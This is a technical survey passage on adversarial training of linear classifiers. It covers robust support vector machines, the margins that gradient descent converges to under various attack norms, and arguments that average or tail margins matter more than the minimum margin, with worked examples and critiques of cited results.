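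M = c + 1/‖w‖p

and the worst-case hinge loss equals the total shortfall from M, measured in distance, divided by M − c. In the example with three points, M is 2 and the signed distances are 2, 1 and −1. The shortfalls are 0, 1 and 3, and dividing their sum by 1.5 gives the loss of 2.67 found above. The penalised support vector machine, with w = 1/2, has a zone of the same width.

A wider zone increases both the total shortfall and the number it is divided by. Adversarial training balances the two, so it maximises a margin only in the loose sense that a soft-margin support vector machine does. The radius c sets a lower limit on the width of the zone, but examples can still lie inside the zone or on the wrong side of the boundary.

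### Robust support vector machines in operations research

Operations researchers arrived at similar classifiers from measurement error. They give each training example a set of positions where it might really lie, and require the margin constraint to hold, up to the usual slack ξ, at every position in the set. The worst position subtracts a fixed amount from the score, so infinitely many constraints reduce to one:

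y·wᵀx − (largest value of wᵀδ over the set) ≥ 1 − ξ

Faccini, Maggioni and Potra (2022), in *Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization Models for Linear Support Vector Machine*, review two decades of these models. The main difference between them is the shape of the set:

| Set of possible errors | Amount subtracted from the score | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Box with half-width rⱼ in coordinate j | Σ rⱼ·\|wⱼ\| | Linear program |
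| Ball of radius r | r‖w‖₂ | Second-order cone program |
| Ellipsoid, a ball of radius r transformed by a matrix A | r‖Aᵀw‖₂ | Second-order cone program |

A second-order cone program allows constraints that keep the length of one linear expression below the value of another. Standard solvers handle both types efficiently. (The problem types in the table assume that the objective contains only the slacks. Adding ½‖w‖₂² to the box version makes it a quadratic program.)

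If the errors are normally distributed and the constraint has to hold with a given probability instead of always, the uncertainty sets are ellipsoids. The sets can differ from one example to the next, for instance when some measurements are less precise, and then no single norm of w describes the effect. *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines* (Asimit, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2021) allows errors in only one chosen feature, which subtracts a multiple of the absolute value of that feature's weight.

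Asimit and colleagues, like many before them, keep the term ½‖w‖₂² in the objective. Bertsimas and colleagues object that this counts robustness twice, because the norm term is already equivalent to protection against an adversary. They minimise only the per-sample worst-case hinge loss. They describe their result as equivalent to the theorem of Xu and colleagues, but that theorem concerns a total budget, a case they treat correctly in an appendix. On non-separable data, the rescaling argument reconciles the boundaries of the two, but the weights differ for a given c.

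Bertsimas and colleagues compared these classifiers on 75 data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection, with up to 245,057 examples and 857 features. They turned each data set into a two-class problem, used 60% of the examples for training, 20% for choosing parameters and 20% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. They measured attacks in the ℓ∞ norm, so the norm of w was ℓ1. They tested another version that also guards against wrong labels by letting the adversary flip a limited number of them.

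| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-robust against unregularised | 37 | 19 | 19 |
| Feature- and label-robust against unregularised | 39 | 20 | 16 |
| Feature- and label-robust against ℓ1-regularised | 26 | 35 | 14 |

The feature-robust classifier is more accurate than an unregularised hinge-loss classifier on about half the data sets and less accurate on a quarter. It has no clear advantage over an ℓ1-regularised support vector machine, with an average difference in test accuracy of 0.2 percentage points and an uncertainty of 0.4. One would expect this if both methods choose from the same family of boundaries and tune one parameter on the same validation data. Results on individual data sets can still differ a lot, as on hill-valley, where the feature-robust classifier reached 96.2% and the regularised one 83.6%. Such gaps could come from the particular parameter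 values tried, or from separable data, where the equivalence does not hold.

The abstract reports an average improvement of 5.3% for support vector machines, but this compares the feature- and label-robust version with no regularisation, only on data sets with many features and low training accuracy. The authors chose the boundary of that subset by hand after seeing the results. Against regularised support vector machines on such data sets, the introduction gives a gain of 2.1%, while the results table gives 0.5% with an uncertainty of 1.1. On the remaining data sets the robust version was 0.7% worse.

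Guarding against wrong labels may be more useful than guarding against feature errors, at least when some labels are wrong. In a simulation with two clusters of 25 points and ten randomly labelled outliers, repeated 2,000 times, the test error was 2.64% with ℓ1 regularisation, 2.52% with feature robustness and 2.40% with label robustness. The term c‖w‖p accounts for small movements of an input, so it does not capture flipped labels.

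These figures all measure accuracy on unperturbed test data. They support the claim that feature robustness works as a regulariser, but they do not show resistance to attack. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, apply the approach directly to adversarial attacks. They train with a hinge loss that penalises every example whose score is less than twice the largest change an attack can cause, and they do not assume separable data. Training a linear classifier is then a linear program and does not require generating adversarial examples. They report performance comparable to leading methods on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They also train non-linear classifiers, for which the fast gradient sign method used in their experiments is a fairly weak test.

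## The view that adversarial training maximises a different margin

On robustly separable data, adversarial training by gradient descent converges to the support vector machine's direction if the attack is Euclidean. Under other attacks, it converges to the robust maximum-margin direction, which depends on the attack's norm and radius and usually differs from the support vector machine's. Norm regularisation does not explain either result, because the effective penalty on such data is zero.

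### A ball around each example

The adversary can move each training example to any point in a set around it. For a Euclidean attack, this set is a ball of radius c. In the plane, an ℓ∞ attack gives a square with sides of length 2c, and an ℓ1 attack gives a diamond. A hard-margin support vector machine trained on every point in these sets would return the robust maximum-margin direction.

That training set is infinite, but only the point of each ball closest to the boundary matters, and the worst-case formula gives its score as y·wᵀx − c‖w‖p. Li and colleagues therefore define a robust support vector machine:

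minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to y·wᵀx ≥ 1 + c‖w‖p for every training example

The solution ŵ is unique because the objective is strictly convex. The Euclidean distance from its boundary to the nearest ball is 1/‖ŵ‖₂, the largest that any hyperplane achieves. This distance is the robust margin γ₂,q(c), which equals γ₂ − c when the balls are Euclidean.

The shape of the balls determines whether the attack changes the best direction. A round ball extends a distance c towards any boundary, so it reduces the margin of every hyperplane by the same amount. A square extends c towards a boundary parallel to one of its sides, but about 1.41c towards a diagonal one. In d dimensions this factor can be as large as √d. An ℓ∞ attack therefore penalises classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

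### The two-point data set under ℓ∞ attacks

The two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), have the same label, so the robust maximum-margin direction points from the origin to the nearest point in the convex hull of the two squares. For c up to 1/4, that point is the lower left corner of the square around (1/2, 1/4), at (1/2 − c, 1/4 − c). For larger c, this square crosses the horizontal axis and the nearest point is (1/2 − c, 0).

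| ℓ∞ radius c | Direction | Euclidean margin | ℓ∞ margin | Robust margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.559 |
| 0.1 | (0.936, 0.351) | 0.556 | 0.432 | 0.427 |
| 0.2 | (0.986, 0.164) | 0.534 | 0.464 | 0.304 |
| 0.25 up to 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 − c |

As the radius c grows, the Euclidean margin falls and the ℓ∞ margin rises. More generally, for any robustly separable data set and any attack norm ℓq, the Euclidean margin never rises and the ℓq margin never falls as c grows. For a direction w of length one, the robust margin is the Euclidean margin minus c‖w‖p. Increasing c penalises ‖w‖p more heavily, so the best direction has the same ‖w‖p and Euclidean margin as before, or smaller values of both. Comparing the best directions at two radii shows that the ratio of the Euclidean margin to ‖w‖p, which is the ℓq margin, does not fall.

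Li and colleagues give an example in which adversarial training maximises neither the Euclidean margin nor the ℓ∞ margin. Their data are (10, 1) with label +1 and (−10, −1) with label −1. The direction (10, 1) maximises the Euclidean margin, and (1, 0) maximises the ℓ∞ margin, which is 10. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size c = 0.5, gradient descent converges to the direction (19, 1), which lies between them.

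Both examples follow a rule that Feng and Paudice prove for a data set with one point. The rule finds the robust maximum-margin direction by subtracting c from the absolute value of each coordinate, replacing any negative result with zero and restoring the signs. Subtracting 0.5 from each coordinate of (10, 1) gives (9.5, 0.5), which has the direction (19, 1). A feature gets zero weight once the attack is strong enough to cancel it. When several examples are equally close to the boundary, the optimality conditions give the same rule for a weighted average of those examples, each multiplied by its label.

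The two margins can differ much more when there are many weak features. One training example, of a kind that Feng and Paudice use elsewhere in their analysis, has a first coordinate of 2 and 10,000 further coordinates of 0.01. A support vector machine trained on this example alone has the example itself as its direction. Its Euclidean margin is √5 ≈ 2.24, but its ℓ∞ margin is only 0.049, because small changes to 10,000 coordinates add up. Using only the first coordinate gives a margin of 2 in both norms. This reduces the Euclidean margin by about 11% and makes the classifier about 40 times more robust to ℓ∞ attacks. Adversarial training with an attack radius of 0.01 already produces this direction, although the data stay robustly separable up to a radius of 2.

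### A margin measured in a mixed norm

The robust support vector machine also has a formulation whose constraints mention only the clean data. Li and colleagues show that, for a suitable constant κ, it has the same direction as the solution of

minimise ‖w‖₂ + κ‖w‖p subject to y·wᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example

The objective is a norm, a mixture of the Euclidean norm and the dual of the attack norm. Minimising a norm under these constraints is equivalent to maximising the margin measured in its dual norm, so adversarial training maximises a margin of the original data. The same term ‖w‖p acts as a penalty on non-separable data.

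Li and colleagues prove only that κ exists. Comparing the optimality conditions of the two problems gives its value:

κ = c / γ₂,q(c)

On the two-point data set, κ is 0.23 at c = 0.1, 1 at c = 0.25 and 4 at c = 0.4. It goes to infinity as c approaches 0.5, because the robust margin goes to zero.

If the attack's ball around each example is extended by the robust margin in every direction, the robust maximum-margin hyperplane just touches the extended balls around the nearest examples. For an ℓ∞ attack in two dimensions, each extended ball is a square with rounded corners. It is a circle at c = 0 and approaches a square as c approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin.

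Calling this "the margin that adversarial training maximises" is accurate but slightly misleading. The formula for κ contains the robust margin, which depends on the data, so two data sets under the same attack can have different mixed norms, and finding the norm requires solving the problem first. The description in terms of balls is more useful in practice because it requires only the attack's norm and radius.

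The Euclidean part of the mixture comes from gradient descent, which measures its steps in the Euclidean norm. Other optimisers can lead to other directions. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024), by Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, cites earlier analyses that found biases beyond the Euclidean margin in two related methods, steepest descent and mirror descent.

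### Convergence for general attack norms

Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the robust maximum-margin direction for ℓq attacks with q strictly between 1 and infinity. They assume the exponential loss, examples no longer than 1, a radius below γq (the largest ℓq margin) and a sufficiently small constant step size. If θ is the angle between w and the robust maximum-margin direction, then after t steps

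1 − cos θ is at most of order log n / log t

where n is the number of examples. In the published version, Li and colleagues describe this as adversarial training adapting gradient descent's implicit bias to the geometry of the attack.

The proof compares how fast the loss falls with how fast w can grow. By definition, every perturbed example extends at least γ₂,q(c) along the robust maximum-margin direction. The gradient is a sum of perturbed examples weighted by their losses, so its length is at least γ₂,q(c) times the worst-case loss L. A small step of length s therefore lowers ln L by roughly γ₂,q(c)·s.

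Let S be the total length of all the steps so far. Then ln L has fallen by about γ₂,q(c)·S. Since no example's loss can exceed nL, every worst-case score is at least γ₂,q(c)·S minus a constant. The length of w is at most S, because w is the sum of the steps. Dividing by this length, the robust margin of w is at least γ₂,q(c) minus a term that vanishes as S grows. No direction has a larger robust margin than γ₂,q(c), and only one direction attains it, so the direction of w must converge to that one.

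This argument does not require the support vectors to span the whole space, which Li and colleagues assume for their fast Euclidean rate, but it gives a slower rate. Because 1 − cos θ is half the squared distance between the two directions, the distance shrinks only like 1/√(log t).

The permitted step sizes are extremely small. Their upper limit is the reciprocal of a sum that contains d^(1 + q/2), all multiplied by an exponential in c√d, where d is the number of features. Li and colleagues' experiment with q = 1000 on four points in the plane used a step size of 0.1, while the theorem requires one below 10^(−140). The proof also has a gap for q above 2. It bounds the curvature of ‖w‖p by a multiple of 1/‖w‖₂, but when p is below 2 this curvature grows without bound as a single weight approaches zero.

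For ℓ∞ attacks, Li and colleagues replace each |wⱼ| in the ℓ1 norm with the smooth function √(wⱼ² + λ), for a small λ. This corresponds to an attack that may exceed the radius c on features with small weights. As λ goes to zero, the smooth problem approaches the ℓ∞ problem, but the step size in their theorem, 1/(1 + 2c/√λ)², also goes to zero. At c = 0.5 and λ = 0.0001, it is below 0.0001. The argument therefore covers approximations to the ℓ∞ attack but doesn't give a usable step size for the attack itself.

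### Any constant step size

Feng and Paudice close this gap. Their ln ln t / ln t rate for ℓ∞ attacks applies to the logistic loss and to every constant step size η. They take the slope of a weight's absolute value to be zero when the weight is zero, as common software does.

The proof splits the weights into w = v·u + r, where u is the robust maximum-margin direction and r is perpendicular to u. The error in direction is at most 2‖r‖₂/v, so the proof needs a lower bound on v and an upper bound on ‖r‖₂.

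The lower bound is the easier half. Write γ for the robust margin γ₂,∞(c). However w has drifted sideways, at least one example has a worst-case score no higher than γv. That example still has a noticeable loss, so each step increases v by at least (ηγ/2)·e^(−γv). This means that e^(γv) grows by at least a fixed amount per step, and hence

v ≥ (1/γ) · ln(1 + ηγ²t/2)

To bound the sideways part, they compare w with other points whose losses they can calculate. Since the worst-case loss L is convex, a gradient step from w to w′ satisfies, for any comparison point z,

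‖w′ − z‖₂² ≤ ‖w − z‖₂² + 2η(L(z) − L(w)) + ‖w′ − w‖₂²

If z has a lower loss than w, the step moves w towards z, up to an error equal to the step's squared length. This holds for any step size and does not require a smooth loss, so the argument avoids the restrictions in Li and colleagues' proof.

The simplest comparison point moves outwards along the line through u, at a distance that grows like (ln t)/γ. Its loss at time t is of order 1/t, so its losses up to time t add up to about ln t. The squared step lengths add up to at most a multiple of v. Together these bounds imply that the squared distance between w and the comparison point is at most of order ln t, so ‖r‖₂ is at most of order √(ln t). Dividing by v gives Li and colleagues' rate of 1/√(ln t), now for any constant step size.

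Feng and Paudice then improve the comparison point by shifting it sideways by about ln ln T for a run of T steps. This makes the losses of the nearest examples almost as low as any sideways shift could make them. At step t, the new point's loss exceeds that of w by at most about 1/(t ln T), apart from small terms with a bounded sum. Over T steps, the total excess is therefore bounded by a constant instead of growing like ln T. They also show that the squared step lengths have a finite sum.

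These estimates do not yet apply at the start of the run, so the comparison begins at time exp((ln ln T)²). This is early enough for the cruder √(ln t) bound to limit the sideways part to about ln ln T. After that, the sideways part can grow by only about another ln ln T, so ‖r‖₂ ends up at most of order ln ln T.

The two-point data set with c = 1/4 shows that no better rate holds in general. The worst-case positions of the two points are (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), which have the same score under (1, 0). The first position alone determines the limiting direction, but the second keeps increasing the second weight. These increases shrink as training proceeds, but slowly enough that the second weight grows like 4 ln ln t, while the first weight grows like 4 ln t. Judging from these leading terms, w is still about 11 degrees from (1, 0) after a million steps and about 7 degrees after a trillion.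 The support vector machine's direction is 26.6 degrees from (1, 0).

The ln ln t factor comes from an exact tie, much like the degenerate cases in Soudry and colleagues' theorem for clean data. At other radii below 1/2 on the same data set, the sideways part stays bounded and the error shrinks like 1/ln t. This is still slow, and Feng and Paudice point out that the analysis by Wang and colleagues does not extend to ℓ∞ attacks, so faster optimisers are not known to help. The loss also may not fall steadily even when the direction converges, and Feng and Paudice construct data on which it keeps rising from time to time.

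Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, so they still compute a linear classifier. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Lyu and Zhu prove that under adversarial training the product of these matrices converges to the maximum-margin direction of the original data. This agrees with the theory for Euclidean attacks, where the ordinary and robust directions coincide. It cannot hold for every attack norm, because a one-layer network is an ordinary linear classifier, and on the two-point data set an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.25 leads to (1, 0) instead of (2, 1). Lyu and Zhu published a further analysis in 2025 using a generalised margin. According to Feng and Paudice, they assume robustly separable data and very small step sizes, as Li and colleagues do.

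### How close the direction comes to the largest ℓq margin

Li and colleagues state that the learned classifier has an ℓq margin of at least c and converges to the maximum ℓq margin classifier as c increases to γq. The second statement follows from the first, because the ℓq margin lies between c and γq and so must approach γq as c does. Training with c at 90% of γq therefore guarantees at least 90% of the largest ℓq margin, while setting c to 10% of γq guarantees only 10%, or the support vector machine's ℓq margin if that is larger.

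Several directions can share the largest ℓq margin. For a single example at (1, 1), every direction with non-negative weights has an ℓ∞ margin of 1. As c approaches γq, adversarial training settles on the tied direction with the largest Euclidean margin, which is (1, 1) in this case.

The direction can also reach the maximum before c reaches γ∞. On the two-point data set it does so at c = 0.25, half of γ∞, because the attack has by then cancelled the second feature of the nearer point. On the four points in Li and colleagues' experiments, the attack doesn't change the direction, and the limit remains (0, 1) at every ℓ∞ radius below γ∞. Their remark that adversarial training changes the implicit bias "no matter how small the perturbation is" therefore holds for their example with (10, 1) but not for all data.

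Adversarial training by gradient descent is an indirect way to maximise the ℓq margin, because the attack radius has to be just below γq, which is unknown in advance. For ℓ∞ attacks, one can instead minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to y·wᵀx ≥ 1 for every training example. The solution to this linear program has exactly the largest ℓ∞ margin, and finding it requires no attack radius.

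## The view that the minimum margin is the wrong quantity

A maximum-margin guarantee, in any norm, describes only the training examples nearest the boundary, but resistance to attack depends on the rest as well. Robust accuracy at radius c is the share of points that are classified correctly and lie more than c from the boundary, so a single very close point hardly affects it. Critics of the margin explanation therefore look at the distances of all the points, usually by averaging them.

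### The average margin

The average margin of w is the mean signed distance from the training points to the boundary:

mean of y·wᵀx / ‖w‖₂ = wᵀm / ‖w‖₂, where m is the mean of yx over the training set

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) define a classifier's robustness as the average distance from the data points to its decision boundary. They contrast this with the smallest distance, which a support vector machine maximises. They count every distance as positive, even for misclassified points. Counting the distances of misclassified points as negative would give the same average if the classifier made no errors.

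For a classifier that makes no errors, the area under the curve of robust accuracy against attack radius equals the average margin. The average margin is therefore the right target if the attack radius is unknown and every radius matters equally.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average margin is largest when w points along m, where it equals ‖m‖₂. On the two-point data set, m is (1/2, 3/8), which has the direction (4, 3):

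| Direction of w | Nearer point | Farther point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), maximum margin | **0.559** | 0.671 | 0.615 |
| (4, 3), maximum average | 0.550 | **0.700** | **0.625** |

For attacks of size between 0.550 and 0.559, only the maximum-margin direction protects both points. Between 0.671 and 0.700, only (4, 3) protects either point. At every other attack size, the two directions are equally robust.

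Adversarial training can also end up near (4, 3), as it did on this data set when the Euclidean radius approached 0.625. On any data, the weights turn towards the direction of m as the radius c rises towards ‖m‖₂. The best weights are zero once c reaches ‖m‖₂, and just below that radius only directions close to m bring the worst-case loss below its value at w = 0. Training therefore leads to the largest minimum margin when Euclidean attacks are weak and to the largest average margin when their radius is just below ‖m‖₂.

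The average margin has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the training method. If the two classes are the same size, m is half the difference between their means, so no error-free linear classifier has an average margin above half the distance between the class means. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the vertical images are also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can separate them only by brightness. With 25 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.02 up or down, the limit is 0.1, although turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of about 2.8. Every image is equally far from the best boundary, so the minimum and average margins are both only 0.1.

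The objection to minimum margins predates this work on attacks. Zhang and Zhou (2013), in *Large Margin Distribution Machine*, replaced the minimum with the mean and variance of the margins, though they aimed to reduce error on new data. *On the Optimization of Margin Distribution* (2022) compares methods, using the support vector machine to represent the minimum margin and its least-squares versions to represent the average.

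### How the average changes during training

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training raises the minimum margin while reducing the average margin, and that this makes models vulnerable. In their clearest experiment, they trained a linear classifier, logistic regression, by gradient descent to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, which a hyperplane can separate, and computed every image's exact distance from the boundary.

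The minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts. The average margin fell sharply after the first few epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. It also fell on test images, while the test error never rose, so overfitting does not explain the decline. The smallest successful perturbations became harder to see.

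This is less surprising than Wu and Yu suggest. At w = 0 the loss has the same slope for every example, so the first step of gradient descent points along m. Training from zero therefore starts with the largest possible average margin and ends with the largest possible minimum margin, and the average cannot be higher at the end than at the start. How far it falls depends on the data. On the two-point data set it falls from 0.625 to 0.615, less than 2%, and Wu and Yu acknowledge that on highly symmetric data maximising the minimum margin need not conflict with maximising the average.

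The experiment also involves no adversary, but it is relevant to adversarial training because training against Euclidean attacks on robustly separable data leads to the same final direction. It should therefore reduce the average margin by the same amount.

Wu and Yu report the same pattern for multi-class linear models and neural networks on CIFAR10, but this evidence is weaker. They give misclassified images a negative distance when computing the minimum and a positive one when computing the average. If some images are misclassified, as many are on the CIFAR10 test set, the minimum is negative. Halving every distance would then raise the minimum towards zero and lower the average, so the two curves can move in opposite directions without any image becoming safer. On MNIST, one convolutional network did not follow the pattern, which Wu and Yu attribute to possible errors in estimating its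 distances.

Their remedy is to reward the average directly. They subtract from the loss a multiple of the mean distance, counting only correctly classified points and capping each distance so that outliers don't dominate. For linear models, this made the average margin two to three times as large as under standard training. For networks they measure distance in the last layer, and add a penalty that limits how much the earlier layers can stretch a perturbation. The results for networks with one hidden layer separate the two ingredients:

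| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 98.2% | 5.1% | 0.80 |
| MNIST, stretch penalty only | 96.0% | 34.1% | 1.36 |
| MNIST, penalty and average margin | 96.0% | 38.4% | 1.41 |
| CIFAR10, standard | 54.0% | 10.0% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR10, stretch penalty only | 50.1% | 32.6% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR10, penalty and average margin | 50.4% | 35.7% | 0.54 |

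The Euclidean attacks have radius 2.0 on MNIST and 0.4 on CIFAR10. Most of the improvement comes from the stretch penalty, and the average-margin term adds only three or four percentage points.

The average-margin method had mixed results against adversarial training. On a larger CIFAR10 network, adversarial training with radius 0.4 was more robust at radii 0.1 to 0.3, and the average-margin method was more robust at 0.4. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. One MNIST network reportedly resists attacks of size 2.0 on 97.3% of images with an average margin of 1.40, but the 97.3% figure implies an average margin of at least 1.9. Either the distance estimates are too low or the attack misses perturbations that would succeed.

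### Average-margin regularisation of support vector machines

Olfat and Aswani (2018), in *Average Margin Regularization for Classifiers*, make a similar change to the support vector machine, and their version stays convex:

minimise λ‖w‖₂² + mean hinge loss − μ · (mean of y·wᵀx)

The last term equals μwᵀm. It adds a multiple of m to the combination of support vectors that otherwise makes up w, so every training example affects the boundary.

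They prove that this can improve both accuracy and robustness, using a distribution built for the purpose. Half the data lie far out, at (10, 0) with label +1 and (−10, 0) with label −1. The other half lie close in, at (1, 2) or (1, −2) with label +1, or at the mirror images with label −1. Suppose that by bad luck every nearby example in the sample is at (1, 2) or its mirror image. The support vector machine then chooses the direction (1, 2), which misclassifies the unseen points at (1, −2). With a suitable μ, the regularised version chooses (11, 2), which is exactly the direction of m. Their error rates over the whole distribution are:

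| Attack size | Support vector machine | With average-margin term |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.63 | 25% | **0%** |
| 0.63 to 1.34 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.34 to 2.24 | **25%** | 50% |
| 2.24 to 4.47 | 50% | 50% |
| 4.47 to 9.84 | 100% | **50%** |

The range where Olfat and Aswani's method is worse, which they describe as very narrow, is wider than the range of small attacks where the method is better. The proof also lets μ depend on the sample, and sets it to zero unless the sample is lopsided in this way. Such samples make up about one in a thousand samples of 40 points.

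They show that, on the same distribution, adversarially training the support vector machine with a Euclidean attack changes nothing at any attack size. They use the fact that a Euclidean attack does not change the best direction as a criticism.

They also tested linear classifiers on MNIST 0s and 1s, training on 10% of the data in each of 50 runs. Under perturbations of size 1.0, accuracy was 98.3% with the average-margin term, 97.9% with adversarial training, 92.1% with ordinary ℓ2 regularisation and 71.4% with ℓ1 regularisation. The average-margin term's lead of 0.4 points over adversarial training is small, and the table gives no measure of spread. The ℓ2 result looks like a tuning problem, because that classifier was only 94.0% accurate under almost no perturbation, while every other method exceeded 99%. For Euclidean attacks, ℓ2 regularisation also yields essentially the same family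 of boundaries as adversarial training.

### From the minimum to the average through the worst tail

The minimum margin and the average margin are the two ends of one scale. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) show this in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, using an adversary that changes the data distribution as a whole. The adversary can move probability anywhere, as long as the average distance moved is at most a budget B. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average movement that turns one into the other. The classifier is chosen to keep the worst-case error rate low.

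The adversary's best strategy is greedy. It pushes the nearest points onto the boundary first, since they cost least, and continues outwards until the budget runs out. It may also move part of a point's probability and leave the rest. If the error rate reaches ρ, the adversary has paid for the nearest share ρ of the points, so

B = ρ × (mean distance of the nearest share ρ)

The mean in brackets is the conditional value-at-risk of the distances at level ρ, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. Misclassified points count as distance zero. For a given budget, the classifier with the lowest worst-case error ρ has the largest conditional value-at-risk at that level. If the data are separable and ρ is no more than one example's share of the data, the conditional value-at-risk is the minimum margin. When ρ is 1, it is the average distance.

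On the two-point data set, keeping the boundary through the origin, the best direction moves as follows:

| Share ρ | Budget B | Best direction | Mean distance of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/2 | up to 0.280 | (2, 1) | 0.559 |
| 3/4 | 0.451 | (3, 2) | 0.601 |
| 1 | 0.625 | (4, 3) | 0.625 |

Adversarial training passes through the same directions as its radius rises above the largest margin.

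The best formal support for the critics is a theorem by Ho-Nguyen and Wright. For n equally weighted, separable examples, it guarantees the maximum-margin separator only when the adversary's budget, measured as average movement per example, is below γ₂/n, where γ₂ is the largest margin. Below that threshold, the total movement is too small to bring even one whole example to the boundary. With 10,000 examples and a margin of 0.5, the threshold is 0.00005. Against an adversary with a larger budget, more of the examples' distances from the boundary matter.

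For linear classifiers, the problem becomes B‖w‖p plus the mean ramp loss, which is the hinge loss cut off at 1. A misclassified point has a loss of 1 however far it is on the wrong side, so the classifier can give up on points it can't fit without the loss growing, but the problem is no longer convex. In tests with 10,000 points in ten dimensions, Ho-Nguyen and Wright flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. The sine of the angle between the learned and the true boundary rose from 0.035 to 0.116 with the ramp loss, and from 0.069 to 0.192 with the hinge loss. These results show resistance to wrong labels, but they don't show resistance to perturbed inputs.

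This criticism applies to the hard-margin support vector machine and the limit of gradient descent that matches it, but soft-margin machines need not depend only on the nearest point. The ν-SVM is a soft-margin version whose parameter ν sets a lower bound on the share of support vectors. *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine* (2014) explains that it minimises the usual norm term plus ν times the conditional value-at-risk of the negative scores. Optimising the length of w for each direction shows that a linear ν-SVM picks the direction with the largest mean signed distance over the nearest share ν, as long as that mean is positive. On the two-point data set, it gives the directions in the table. *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2021) similarly derives the standard soft-margin machine as a conditional value-at-risk approximation to minimising the error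 rate.

### Points inside and outside the attack radius

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, criticise the fixed radius of adversarial training instead. They consider an update that lowers one training point's worst-case loss. They say that if the point is further from the boundary than the radius, adversarial training maximises a lower bound on its distance. If it is closer, training maximises only an upper bound, which may not increase the distance.

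In the linear case the claim can be checked exactly. Let D be the point's distance from the boundary in the attack's norm. Its worst-case score is ‖w‖p(D − c), so an update to w′ and D′ lowers the loss exactly when

‖w′‖p(D′ − c) > ‖w‖p(D − c)

If the length ‖w‖p stays fixed, this says that D′ > D. Lowering the loss then increases the distance, whether the point started inside the radius or outside it. The distinction matters only when the length changes. Two updates for the nearer point of the two-point data set, under Euclidean attacks, show what can go wrong:

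| | Outside the radius, c = 0.25 | Inside the radius, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in w | length 1 along (2, 1) to length 2 along (1, 0) | length 2 along (2, 1) to length 0.5 along (1, 0) |
| Worst-case score | 0.309 to 0.500 | −0.082 to −0.050 |
| Ding and colleagues' bound | lower bound, 0.250 to 0.345 | upper bound, 0.600 to 0.664 |
| Actual distance | 0.559 to 0.500 | 0.559 to 0.500 |

Both updates lower the loss and raise the bound, as the theorem requires, but both also bring the point closer to the boundary. The theorem is correct, but maximising a lower bound is a weak guarantee. It ensures only that a point outside the radius stays outside. A point inside the radius can move closer to the boundary only if the weights shrink.

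Ding and colleagues also say that adversarial training "gives up" on hard points. They trained CIFAR10 networks and estimated how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary. After adversarial training with a fixed Euclidean radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after training with their own method. Misclassified images count as distance zero, so part of the gap may come from a difference in training accuracy.

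A linear classifier does not give up in this sense, because the logistic and exponential losses are steepest for the points with the worst scores. However, the radius does change how much the other points count. On the two-point data set, the farther point has no influence on the limiting direction at radii below 0.559, but at c = 0.6, with the exponential loss, it has about half as much influence as the nearer one.

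Max-margin adversarial training gives each correctly classified point its own radius, equal to its current distance from the boundary, and increases that distance until it reaches a cap. For a linear classifier, the cap determines which margin the method maximises. On the two-point data set, any cap from 0.559 to 0.671 gives the maximum-margin direction, and any cap of 0.7 or more gives the maximum-average direction.

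A fixed radius can be too large. With an ℓ∞ radius of 24/255, standard adversarial training left a CIFAR10 network with 10.9% clean accuracy, about what guessing gives. Similarly, a linear classifier collapses to w = 0 once c reaches ‖m‖₂. Ding and colleagues raised the radius gradually, which brought the network's clean accuracy to 58.4%. Gradual increases wouldn't help a linear classifier trained to convergence, because its worst-case loss is convex and has the same minimum whatever the schedule.

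### What a high average can hide

Defenders of the minimum margin can reply that it is the only one of these quantities that guarantees anything about every point. If a single successful attack is unacceptable, a large average is not enough, because some points may still lie close to the boundary.

The average margin can also rise when the classifier misclassifies some points. Take two examples at (10, 0) and (−1, 1), both labelled +1, with the boundary through the origin. The maximum-margin direction puts both at distance 0.905. The direction of m has an average margin of 4.53 but puts the second example on the wrong side. If the classifier has an intercept and three quarters of the examples are positive, each unit the boundary moves in the negative direction raises the average signed distance by half a unit, without limit. Olfat and Aswani's objective then has no minimum for μ above 1/2,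 because the reward for moving the boundary grows faster than the hinge loss on the negative examples.

Fawzi and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that always gives one answer, which is perfectly robust but useless. According to Ho-Nguyen and Wright, researchers seldom maximise the expected distance because lower error tends to come with a lower expected distance. Wu and Yu, and also Ding and colleagues, count only correctly classified points and cap their distances. This removes the unlimited reward for large distances, but a gain at one point can still offset a loss at another.

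The problem has arisen in practice with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The vote certifies a radius within which no attack can succeed, and researchers often rank methods by the average of these radii. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that gives every input the same answer can reach an arbitrarily high average, given enough noisy copies. In their example with two equally common classes, 200 copies per input are enough for this classifier to get a higher average than one that classifies 90% of the copies of every input correctly.

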